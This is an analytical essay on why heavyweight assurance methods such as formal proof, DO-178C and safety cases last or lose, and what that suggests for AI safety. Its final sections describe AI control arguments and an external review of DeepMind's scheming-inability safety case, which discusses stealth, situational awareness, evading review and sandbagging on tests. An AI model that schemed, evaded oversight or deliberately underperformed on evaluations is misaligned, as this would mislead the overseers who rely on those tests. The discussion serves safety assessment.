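An engineer using B starts with a short mathematical description of what the system must do. For a track divided into sections, the description might include the invariant that two trains never have permission to enter the same section. The engineer then adds detail in steps, such as how the computer stores each train's position and how it grants permission. At each step, a program lists the statements the engineer must prove to show that the new version still satisfies the previous one. The last version is simple enough for another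 program to translate into ordinary code.

For line 14, Matra's engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Software automatically proved about 92 per cent of the roughly 27,800 statements that needed proof, and people guided the proofs of the other 2,250 or so in about seven person-months. The team did not test the pieces of this code separately. In 1999 its members reported that nobody had found a bug in the code after the proof, either in tests of the whole system or since the line opened in October 1998.

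Seven person-months is far less than the effort for seL4, partly because it leaves out the work of writing 115,000 lines of B. The train software was also easier to prove, since it was mostly simple logic and its developers had designed it for proof from the start. The engineers who used B for a later shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport had to guide only about 3 per cent of the proofs by hand.

### Aircraft: detailed evidence, little proof

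Aircraft makers use much less formal proof. Their main software standard is DO-178C, which an industry committee published in 2011. It descends from a 1982 document that engineers wrote after realising that aircraft software had become complex enough for design errors to matter. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) counts 71 for the most critical software. In the 1993 edition, DO-178B, the number ranged from 66 at the top level to 28 at the fourth.

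Many of the objectives concern the links between stages of the work. Reviewers check that every requirement for the aircraft system appears in the software requirements, and that the software requirements contain nothing extra. Engineers must also show that their tests are thorough. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a warning might have to sound when the aircraft is low, its landing gear is up and the pilot has not silenced the alarm. Four tests are enough to check this. In one, all three conditions hold and the warning sounds. In each of the others, a different condition is reversed and the warning stays silent.

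The standard is formally optional. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. A company that chooses the standard has to meet every objective for its level of software, while one that prefers another method has to explain why that method is safe enough. Rushby considers this hard because the standard never explains why its own methods are safe enough. In practice, airliner manufacturers have little reason to try anything else.

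A supplement called DO-333 sets out how companies can use formal methods to meet some of the objectives. American and European regulators recognise it, and Airbus had already replaced some tests of small pieces of code with proofs on the A380. But regulators' recognition did not make proof routine. NASA expected companies to need more guidance, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write the worked examples in NASA's *DO-333 case studies*.

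Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. That distinction mattered more after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The flight-control software met its requirements, but those requirements let it push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor. Even the good record before those crashes is hard to credit to particular rules. Rushby considered the industry's practices undeniably effective but added that "we do not really know why they are effective".

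### How safety cases spread

DO-178C specifies what evidence a manufacturer should collect but leaves out the argument that connects it to safety. In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the evidence and has to supply the argument. British nuclear engineers began working this way soon after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation required it from 1965. Their early safety cases were narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, Britain considered buying an American type of reactor with a computerised shutdown system. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to set out explicitly how each piece of evidence supported the conclusion.

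In 1972, a committee under Lord Robens recommended that the people who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it. It wanted the law to set goals and let companies work out how to meet them. Offshore oil and gas were still under older rules on 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The crew had set the firefighting pumps to manual to protect divers, and nobody could reach the controls once the fire had started. According to Zotov's *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021), Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, concluded that complying with detailed rules had not been enough to ensure safety.

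Regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before acceptance and 575 more that might prevent it, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In response, operators installed new equipment and improved fire protection on escape routes, among other changes.

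Safety cases also became part of British defence procurement. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that European railway and international car standards require them too. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for safety cases for infusion pumps.

### Building the argument

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump as an example. The first three rows below follow his argument, and the rest carry it down to invented evidence:

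| Level | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| 1 | Reasoning | The maker has listed three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The pump is adequately safe if the risk from each is as low as reasonably practicable |
| 2 | Claim | The risk of low blood sugar is as low as reasonably practicable |
| 2 | Reasoning | The pump could cause it by delivering too much insulin. A separate sensor stops the pump at the prescribed dose, and any further safeguard would cost far more than it was worth |
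| 3 | Evidence | The sensor stopped the pump in all 2,000 simulated overdoses, and engineers have costed the further safeguards |

The case must also define "routine use" and identify the exact model of pump. A reviewer can then challenge each link. A hospital report of an overdose despite the sensor would be direct evidence against the second claim. If a nurse could enter the wrong dose as the limit, the results of the 2,000 tests would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim, because the sensor would allow the wrong dose. And if the maker overlooked the risk of electric shock to the patient, the pump could be dangerous even if every statement about the three listed hazards were true.

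Rushby wants engineers to confine uncertainty to the evidence, so that each step of reasoning follows from the claims below it as strictly as in a proof. The pump's maker would then have to add a claim that its list of hazards is complete, and reviewers could ask how the maker knows.

Real safety arguments have many levels. In the mid-1990s, researchers at York found that readers of industrial safety cases often had to work out the argument from the prose themselves. Engineers began to draw the arguments as diagrams, with arrows connecting boxes for claims and evidence, but some eventually grew to several yards long.

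### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400°C. The aircraft's original design and later modifications had created the danger decades earlier, and its safety case should have exposed it. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the manufacturers had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on the case.

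Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent review of the accident, published in October 2009, and later summarised his findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The aircraft's operators had taken no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although it did not deal properly with 40 per cent of the risks. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

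Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He found that military safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants wrote many of them without ever seeing the aircraft, and made them long partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was good. Witnesses at Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had made similar complaints about railway safety cases.

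But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. He called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. The Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator created after the review, still requires safety cases for military aircraft.

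### Do safety cases invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than poor workmanship. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the rest. In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson, 2014, *NYTimes*), she added that reviewers have the same bias and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were wrong.

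Leveson also doubted that regulators could judge safety cases. Inspectors have to evaluate whatever argument a company makes instead of applying a fixed set of rules. One European regulator told her that his industry's systems were too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted companies' risk calculations. He could not explain how they knew the calculations were right. Safety cases also need many more inspectors. Leveson counted about one inspector per offshore installation in Britain and Norway, and about 60 for 3,500 installations in the United States.

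Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the North Sea regime at HSE, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted the danger of confirmation bias and said this was why British and Australian regulators challenged safety cases so hard. He thought Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he considered a badly flawed version of the method. Leveson had also cited the excellent record of American nuclear submarines, whose builders follow strict rules and write no safety cases. Wilkinson answered that one navy runs a few classes of similar submarines, whereas many companies run offshore installations that differ widely in design. Rules detailed enough for every installation would be much harder to write.

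Other defenders want to build criticism into the method. Hawkins asks engineers to stop after each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. This should at least stop them from writing the whole case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. But it doesn't solve the problem of the reviewers. Rushby worries that a safety case written for a single product gets much less outside scrutiny than a standard that a whole industry has argued over. He suggests that industries agree on templates for engineers to adapt to each product.

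Because Wilkinson's defence depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff, much of Leveson's practical objection still holds. A country that cannot provide such a regulator may do better with rules.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

A method can last because the law requires it, even if it doesn't work. British law has required offshore safety cases for more than thirty years, so their continued use, unlike Intel's use of proof, is little evidence that they work.

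HSE's 1995 evaluation contains the most specific figures for offshore safety cases. With the operators' planned improvements, the estimated number of deaths on 13 installations fell by 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. But these were calculations from the safety cases, and the improvements were not all finished. HSE selected the 13 because their safety cases contained enough figures, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. HSE also warned that other laws, business decisions and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed.

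Managers and workers were mostly positive about the regulations. Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks. This doesn't prove that the risks were well managed, since people might feel confident even when a safety case is bad. Nine of 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 gave more credit to Cullen's report. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying with the regulations.

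Rushby writes that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, but he gives no source and makes no comparison with other countries or industries. Leveson's 2011 paper claimed the opposite, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source either. He also thinks that ordinary injury statistics don't help, because a company can prevent falls and cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely.

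Major disasters are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of no disaster in 20 years is then 61 per cent with safety cases and 37 per cent without them. Two decades without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases worked.

Researchers who favour the method admit this weakness. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for its value poor, although practitioners generally think it helps. They note that safety cases certainly cost money that companies might otherwise spend on other safety work, so the method should be compared with that work. They want researchers to watch how engineers write safety cases and test rival explanations of how the writing might help. One possible explanation is that engineers benefit mainly from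 having to understand their own system. If so, a tool that wrote the safety case for them could remove the benefit.

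## What explains the pattern, and does it apply to safety methods?

Any explanation of why OSI and SGML lost also has to account for why chipmakers, railways and oil companies still use heavyweight methods. Programmers, economists and sociologists have offered several explanations. Most explain some of the losses well, but are much less useful for explaining why other heavyweight methods have lasted.

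### Worse is better

Programmers often explain these defeats with the slogan "worse is better". It comes from Richard Gabriel, whose company sold software for the programming language Lisp. In 1990 he tried to explain to a Lisp conference why the operating system Unix and the language C had spread and Lisp had not. *The Rise of Worse is Better* contrasts two styles of design. Designers who follow "the right thing" refuse to accept incorrect behaviour, and they will complicate a program's code to keep it simple for its users. Designers who follow "worse is better" put simple code first, and they give up some completeness, consistency and even correctness to get it.

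Suppose a program requests a slow operation from the operating system, such as reading a file, and an interruption arrives halfway through. The system should ideally back out, handle the interruption and then resume the request without involving the program. Early Unix sometimes just returned an error code. Programmers had to check for it and retry the request, and a program could crash if its author forgot. But this approach required almost no code from Unix's designers, whereas the full solution took about a hundred pages.

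Gabriel argued that simple systems spread because they run on small, cheap machines and provide 50 to 80 per cent of what people want. Once people depend on such a system, they improve it until it provides perhaps 90 per cent. A system designed to be "the right thing" from the start arrives late, when most of the experts are already working on the simple one.

This describes SMTP and HTML well, including the later improvements. But Gabriel also said the first version has to be "basically good", a condition people often forget. He thought C failed this test for AI software. Unless someone can say in advance what counts as basically good, the explanation fits every outcome, because anyone can say that a simple system that failed wasn't good enough.

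Gabriel also attacked his own argument. In *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the pseudonym Bourbaki, he pointed out that Unix had never competed directly with the better operating systems he had in mind, which ran on the expensive PDP-10. Unix ran on the much cheaper PDP-11, where the main alternative was far worse, and later on the VAX, which cost a fifth as much as a PDP-10. Unix may therefore have won because its hardware was cheaper. Gabriel's argument also doesn't explain why Intel's engineers took up proof when they already had quick, simple tests.

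### Network effects and lock-in

Economists have put more weight on the network effect, and their favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that typists learned the layout most offices had, while offices bought the layout most typists knew. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so by the mid-1890s the industry was stuck with QWERTY.

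QWERTY is a weaker example than its fame suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that it was worse than Dvorak, its best-known rival. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) add that QWERTY suited the original typewriter, which tended to jam when someone typed two letters in a row whose metal bars were neighbours. A 145,000-word book by Mark Twain contains 146 such pairs with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak. Avoiding jams was a good reason for the inventors to choose QWERTY, but it doesn't by itself explain why people kept the layout on machines that no longer jammed.

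Railway gauge is a firmer example. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that George Stephenson copied the width of his tracks from older coal tramways. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how people could end up with an inferior technology even if everyone chose sensibly. In one of his examples, each new user's benefit depends on how many people have already adopted the same technique:

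| Earlier adopters of the same technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Benefit from technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person would get 10 from A or 4 from B, so they choose A. For the next person, A is slightly better than before and B is still at 4, so they also choose A. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person gets 19, but would have got 31 if everyone had chosen B.

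Liebowitz and Margolis objected that somebody who owned B could pay people to start using it. If the benefit rises steadily between the figures in the table, the owner would have to pay the first 20 users about 63 in total to match what A offers. Later users would gain so much from B that the owner could charge them enough to recover the money. Puffert replied that people often cannot tell in advance which technique will improve more. TCP/IP did have such a sponsor in ARPA, which paid for much of the early software.

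Laboratory experiments also give mixed results on whether the better platform wins. In a study reported by HKUST (2010), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found that the market always moved to the better platform. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, got much the same result with Norwegian students. They then raised the reward for one unstable arrangement on the worse platform. In theory this should have made no difference, but in one version of the game the better platform's share stayed below 30 per cent for the last ten rounds. Giving the worse platform a few rounds without competition also made players less likely to switch.

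Lock-in is therefore possible but far from inevitable. It helps explain why TCP/IP's lead kept growing and why IPv6 spread so slowly, but not why programmers preferred testing to proof, since neither has much of a network effect.

### Why prevention spreads slowly

The communication scholar Everett Rogers studied why some new practices spread faster than others. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* lists the five attributes he considered important. Two formal methods come out very differently on them:

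| Attribute | Model checking at Amazon | Full proof on the scale of seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: is it better than what people do now? | It found bugs that tests had missed | It gives much stronger assurance, at a much higher cost |
| Compatibility: does it suit people's values and experience? | Its promoters presented it as a kind of testing | Few programmers have ever written a proof |
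| Complexity: is it hard to understand and use? | Two to three weeks to learn | Years of specialist work |
| Trialability: can people try it on a small scale? | Yes, on one algorithm | Only after writing a specification |
| Observability: can others see the results? | A list of steps that leads to a bug | Mostly failures that never happen |

These attributes explain 49 to 87 per cent of the variation in how fast people adopt new practices, according to *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*. The figures probably overstate the attributes' influence, because Rogers was concerned with how people perceive a practice, and people who have already adopted one are likely to think well of it.

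Rogers's work on prevention is more relevant to safety. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), he argued that people are slow to adopt a practice that requires action now to avoid something bad later, partly because the reward is delayed. The reward may also be invisible, because a company can't tell whether it prevented an explosion or was never going to have one. This would help explain why several of the lasting methods came after a disaster. The Pentium recall and the Piper Alpha fire showed people what the methods were supposed to prevent.

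Researchers have mostly tested this idea in health. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* found only a few studies in other fields, including one on how people protect themselves from cyberattacks.

### Asking for no more than necessary

The computer scientist Micah Beck thinks designers should make a shared standard as weak as its purpose allows. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, calls one specification weaker than another if everything it promises follows from the other. He compares a standard to the narrow waist of an hourglass, with the systems that can provide it below and the applications that people can build on it above. If *S* is weaker than *T*, then:

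- every system that can provide *T* can also provide *S*
- every application that people can build on *S* they can also build on *T*.

Suppose specification *S* requires a network to try to deliver each packet, and *T* also requires it to deliver every packet in order. A mobile network with patchy coverage can meet *S* but not *T*, while a program that can't handle missing packets needs *T*. Designers should therefore list the applications they consider necessary and choose a "minimally sufficient" specification, which supports all of them but couldn't be weakened without losing at least one application.

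IP is close to this ideal. OSI fits the principle less neatly than it seems to, because a heavy standard can still be too weak. Its documents were enormous, but they allowed two incompatible network services, so two products could both conform and still not work together.

A weak promise can also take a lot of work to establish. "This program always stops" promises very little, but proving it for eleven lines of code in 1979 took ingenuity. Beck's theorem covers which systems could meet a standard, but not how much work that would take or whether anyone would do it. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) cautions that other considerations may decide any particular design.

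In *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance* (Communications of the ACM), Beck applies the principle to AI. Developers risk less by ignoring a voluntary standard than by breaking a regulation, so he advises the writers of voluntary standards to leave out rules that are merely desirable. He admits that this is difficult when people disagree about the goal. If the goal is to show that a model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a mass-casualty event, even the lightest method that suffices may be very heavy.

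### Committee politics

Members of a standards committee often gain from different outcomes, and they can delay the work or insist on adding their own features. This happened to OSI, but the IETF, the internet standards body whose protocols won out over OSI's, had similar problems. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from the standards.

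Delay can keep a technology from being widely adopted if the network becomes hard to change in the meantime. *ex uno pluria* (2017) describes this happening to multicast, a way of sending the same data to many receivers at once. By the time engineers had agreed on practical techniques, the internet's infrastructure was too rigid for multicast to be widely deployed.

Politics doesn't explain why proof stayed rare in ordinary software, where no committee blocked it. And the aircraft standard has lasted even though an industry committee wrote it.

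### Ten cases compared

In all ten cases below, engineers had a lighter alternative that offered some benefit sooner. That helps explain why people usually start with lightweight practice, but it cannot explain why four of the heavyweight methods lasted.

| Heavyweight method | Network effect | Rival interests on a committee | Cheap to correct faults after release? | Who could insist on it? | Outcome |
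|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI networking | Strong | Yes | Usually | US government, but with easy waivers | Displaced |
| SGML and XHTML on the Web | Strong | Some | Yes | Nobody | Displaced |
| HL7 version 3 messages | Strong | Yes | Not always | Nobody, for most users | Displaced |
| Proof for ordinary software | Weak | No | Yes | Nobody | Displaced |
| A1 secure operating systems | Moderate, since buyers wanted familiar software | No | No, once secrets have leaked | US government, which usually asked for less | Displaced |
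| DOD-STD-2167A documents | Weak | No | Sometimes | US Defense Department | Displaced |
| Proof for Intel chips | Weak | No | No | Intel | Lasted |
| Proof for Paris line 14 | Weak | No | No | RATP, the buyer | Lasted |
| DO-178C for airliners | Weak | Some | No | Aviation regulators | Lasted |
| Offshore safety cases | Weak | No | No | British regulator | Lasted |

The methods that lasted were all applied where faults were expensive or impossible to correct after release, and where somebody who could stop the product wanted the method used. Strong network effects and committee quarrels appear in only about half of the defeats.

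Neither condition was enough on its own. A security failure could do permanent damage, but most government buyers did not ask for A1. The Defense Department did insist on 2167A, but abandoned it after seeing the results, which shows that a mandate lasts only as long as its enforcers believe in it.

This explanation fits the ten cases partly because it comes from them. The lasting methods also share other features, such as products that change slowly and companies that can afford specialists, and ten cases are too few to separate their effects.

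### The missing cases

The losing cases in the table are famous because powerful institutions backed the heavyweight side and it lost anyway. Detailed standards that win as expected attract less attention. For example, large committees wrote the long, exact standards for mobile phone networks, and phones all over the world follow them.

Lightweight failures are missing too. Suppose engineers start 1,000 lightweight standards and 100 heavyweight ones, and 5 per cent of each succeed. Anyone who looks only at the successes will see 50 lightweight standards and 5 heavyweight ones, although both kinds had the same chance of succeeding. People will forget most of the 950 lightweight failures but remember some of the 95 heavyweight ones for the money they wasted.

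A fair sample would start with every standard that a given set of organisations and companies proposed in certain years, including those nobody adopted. Researchers would use the original documents to rate how heavy each standard was, without knowing what happened to it. They would also record who required it, who paid for it and whether it had a rival for the same job.

Researchers would also need to define success in advance. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) offers a starting point, based on internet protocols that succeeded to varying degrees. Thaler and Aboba call a protocol successful if people use it for its original purpose and on the scale its designers intended, and "wildly successful" if it goes far beyond either. For a safety method, researchers would also have to compare accidents, since a method can spread widely without making anything safer.

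### Would a company pay for it?

The table suggests that it matters a great deal who bears the harm. Suppose a safety method costs a company $5 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by half a percentage point. On average it saves society 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, which is ten times its cost. But a company that would bear only 1 per cent of the loss saves $0.5 million on average, so it declines. It will adopt the method if

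share of the loss × reduction in risk × size of the loss > cost of the method.

With these figures, its share must rise above 10 per cent or the cost must fall more than tenfold, to below $0.5 million.

Intel itself bore most of the cost of the Pentium bug, so a $6 million proof is worth the money if it cuts the chance of another $475 million loss by at least 1.3 percentage points.

A race makes adoption harder. Suppose the safety work also delays a product by a month, during which the company loses $20 million in profit to its rivals:

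| Company's share of the loss | Average saving to the company | Adopts at a cost of $5 million? | Adopts if delay adds $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | No | No |
| 20% | $10 million | Yes | No |
| 60% | $30 million | Yes | Yes |

The method is now worthwhile for the company only if the company bears more than half of the loss. For society, much of the $20 million has only moved from one company to another. If every company had to do the same work, none would lose customers by doing it, and the threshold would fall back towards 10 per cent.

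Voluntary agreement might not achieve this. *Architectural innovation* (2012) compares the slow spread of better network technologies to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each hesitates to commit in case the others don't, but nobody wants to leave once everyone has joined. In a race, a company has a reason to leave the agreement even after everyone has joined, because it can release its product while its rivals are still doing safety work.

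Liability also has limits, because a company worth less than $1 billion cannot pay 10 per cent of a $10 billion loss. The reduction in risk is usually the least certain number. If the method cuts the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, it saves society $5 million, which is what it costs. The evidence on safety cases is too poor to tell these two possibilities apart.

### Why winners grow heavier

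The lightweight option rarely stays light after it wins. Gabriel expected people to keep improving a simple system once they depended on it. XML began as a short specification and grew into a collection of standards, and companies added layers of roles and planning to Scrum.

New users bring new needs, and adding something to a system they already use is often easier than switching to another. Failures also lead to new rules. There is an obvious reason to add a check after an accident, but anyone who removes one may be blamed for the next accident.

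The result can be as bulky as the method it replaced, but people built it up in steps that each seemed worthwhile at the time. They might have rejected it if they had been required to adopt all of it at the start.

### What carries over to AI

AI safety methods have weak network effects, so permanent lock-in is less likely than it was for OSI. This helps heavyweight methods only modestly, because their cost and delay can still put developers off.

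Some AI failures are impossible to patch. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. It cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), or undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with the model's help. Such failures favour heavyweight methods, as they did for chips and aircraft. But much of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer, so preventing it would be worth far more to society than to the developer, unless the law made the developer pay for it.

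There are few frontier developers, which makes it more practical for somebody to require them to use a safety method. Leveson worried about a shortage of inspectors in the offshore industry, but a shortage would matter less here, since a regulator could assign a whole team to each developer. However, having few developers also means that fewer people will use each method and find its faults, and that one company's refusal can wreck a voluntary agreement.

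Rapid change favours lightweight practice. Developers release new models within months, while a modest change to seL4 required a person-year of new proof. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that detailed technical requirements give developers clear guidance but go out of date more easily. They favour voluntary standards from open committees, which they expect to adapt faster than regulation. They concede, however, that nobody has to follow these standards and that industry may capture the committees.

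Mueller and Yoo also distinguish technical standards from management standards, which cover how a company organises its work. A rule that someone outside the development team must approve each release could still make sense after the technology has changed completely, while a required test for one kind of model might not.

Because AI changes rapidly, heavyweight methods take more work, whatever the law requires. The risk of irreversible harm and the small number of developers favor these methods, but mainly if somebody makes developers bear the harm or can block a release. Otherwise, the older cases suggest that lightweight practice will win.

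### Four predictions

Each of these predictions could turn out to be wrong, and the evidence against it would look different in each case.

1. Developers will voluntarily adopt cheap pieces that are useful separately, such as a single evaluation or a template for one part of a safety argument. It would count against this if they ignored such pieces or mostly took up complete methods without any outside pressure.

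2. Developers will dilute full-form methods unless law or liability backs them. They might keep the name "safety case" but narrow its scope, or drop the duty to prove that the risk is acceptable. The best counterexample would be a developer that, with no legal duty, kept writing full safety cases for several years and held back a profitable model because one was not convincing.

3. Formal proof will settle on components with stable specifications, such as the software that controls which files an AI agent can open. Developers will seldom use it to show that a whole model is harmless, because nobody can yet state that requirement exactly. Routine proofs about the behaviour of whole frontier models would refute this, and so would a lack of proof even for the stable components.

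4. The lightweight replacements will grow heavier. Longer system cards would be weak evidence, since documents often grow without changing what anyone does. Stronger evidence would be more required tests, more people who must approve a release and more findings that can stop one. If developers kept releasing models just as easily however long their reports became, the prediction would have failed.

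## Are AI developers adopting safety cases?

Google requires a safety case before it releases certain models. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, though it has started to build parts of one into its training process. Anthropic promised something very close to a safety case for models that could do AI research. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it judged that its newest model was still below that capability threshold.

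### What researchers proposed in 2024

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed that AI developers write a safety case before each major deployment. As Feakins and colleagues point out, they justified the idea by its record elsewhere: six British industries already presented safety evidence this way. Clymer's group described four arguments that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
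- The model might be able to cause one, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- The model could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

A developer can support the first argument largely with evaluations, but that argument no longer holds once a model is capable enough. The third argument needs evidence about how a model would behave in untested situations.

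That October, Buhl and colleagues proposed that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support research on them, and help outside reviewers get established. Governments might later use the cases to check whether companies were complying with any regulations they passed. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. Its researchers sketched an inability case for cyberattacks and a control case, which showed developers what such documents might look like.

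### Google's rule

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would make a model that reached a critical capability level generally available only after an internal governance body had approved its safety case (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September, it extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of some models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A model that speeds up AI research could do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

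In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google still asks for a safety case at that level, but as a supplement to a "residual risk assessment". Its staff add safeguards, test how easily people can get round them and estimate how much risk remains. An internal body reviews both documents and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Staff may revise them after release if incidents reveal something new.

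The same version introduced a lower set of thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for harm that would be significant but not severe. When a model reaches one, Google has to assess the remaining risk but does not have to write a safety case.

Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. An oil company could hardly get a dangerous platform accepted by pointing to a worse one nearby. Comparing against rivals makes more sense for AI, because an attacker whom Google turns away can use the other model, but it also means that one careless developer lowers the standard for the rest.

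Only Google employees decide whether the company's safety cases are good enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a mostly favourable commentary, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### What happened when outsiders read a case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's most capable models. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two premises:

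1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need two abilities. One is to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could ("stealth"). The other is at least a basic understanding of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested ("situational awareness").
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of both.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so the developers did not have to show the model had good intentions, which is much harder.

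Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby helped develop, in which reviewers look for any credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

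Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too soon on one person's view. They then checked the logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

The reviewers had trouble working out what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy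 the model or had written it only as research.

They disputed the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, faulty software had access to an important system and ordinary checks failed to stop it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

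The second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. A defender of the case could also say that accidents are irrelevant to an argument about scheming, but CrowdStrike's update weakens DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it, since a scheming model might need to get only one bad change past a tired reviewer.

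For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the dangerous ability than if it had it. Suppose they start with even odds, and a model without the ability fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, while a model with it fails 30 per cent of the time, either because the tests are too narrow or because it deliberately does badly (sandbagging). If the model fails, the chance that it lacks the ability rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. That is useful evidence, but far from enough for a system that could cause a disaster.

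Those figures are invented. The reviewers chose not to put their own numbers in the main text because estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly at these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging.

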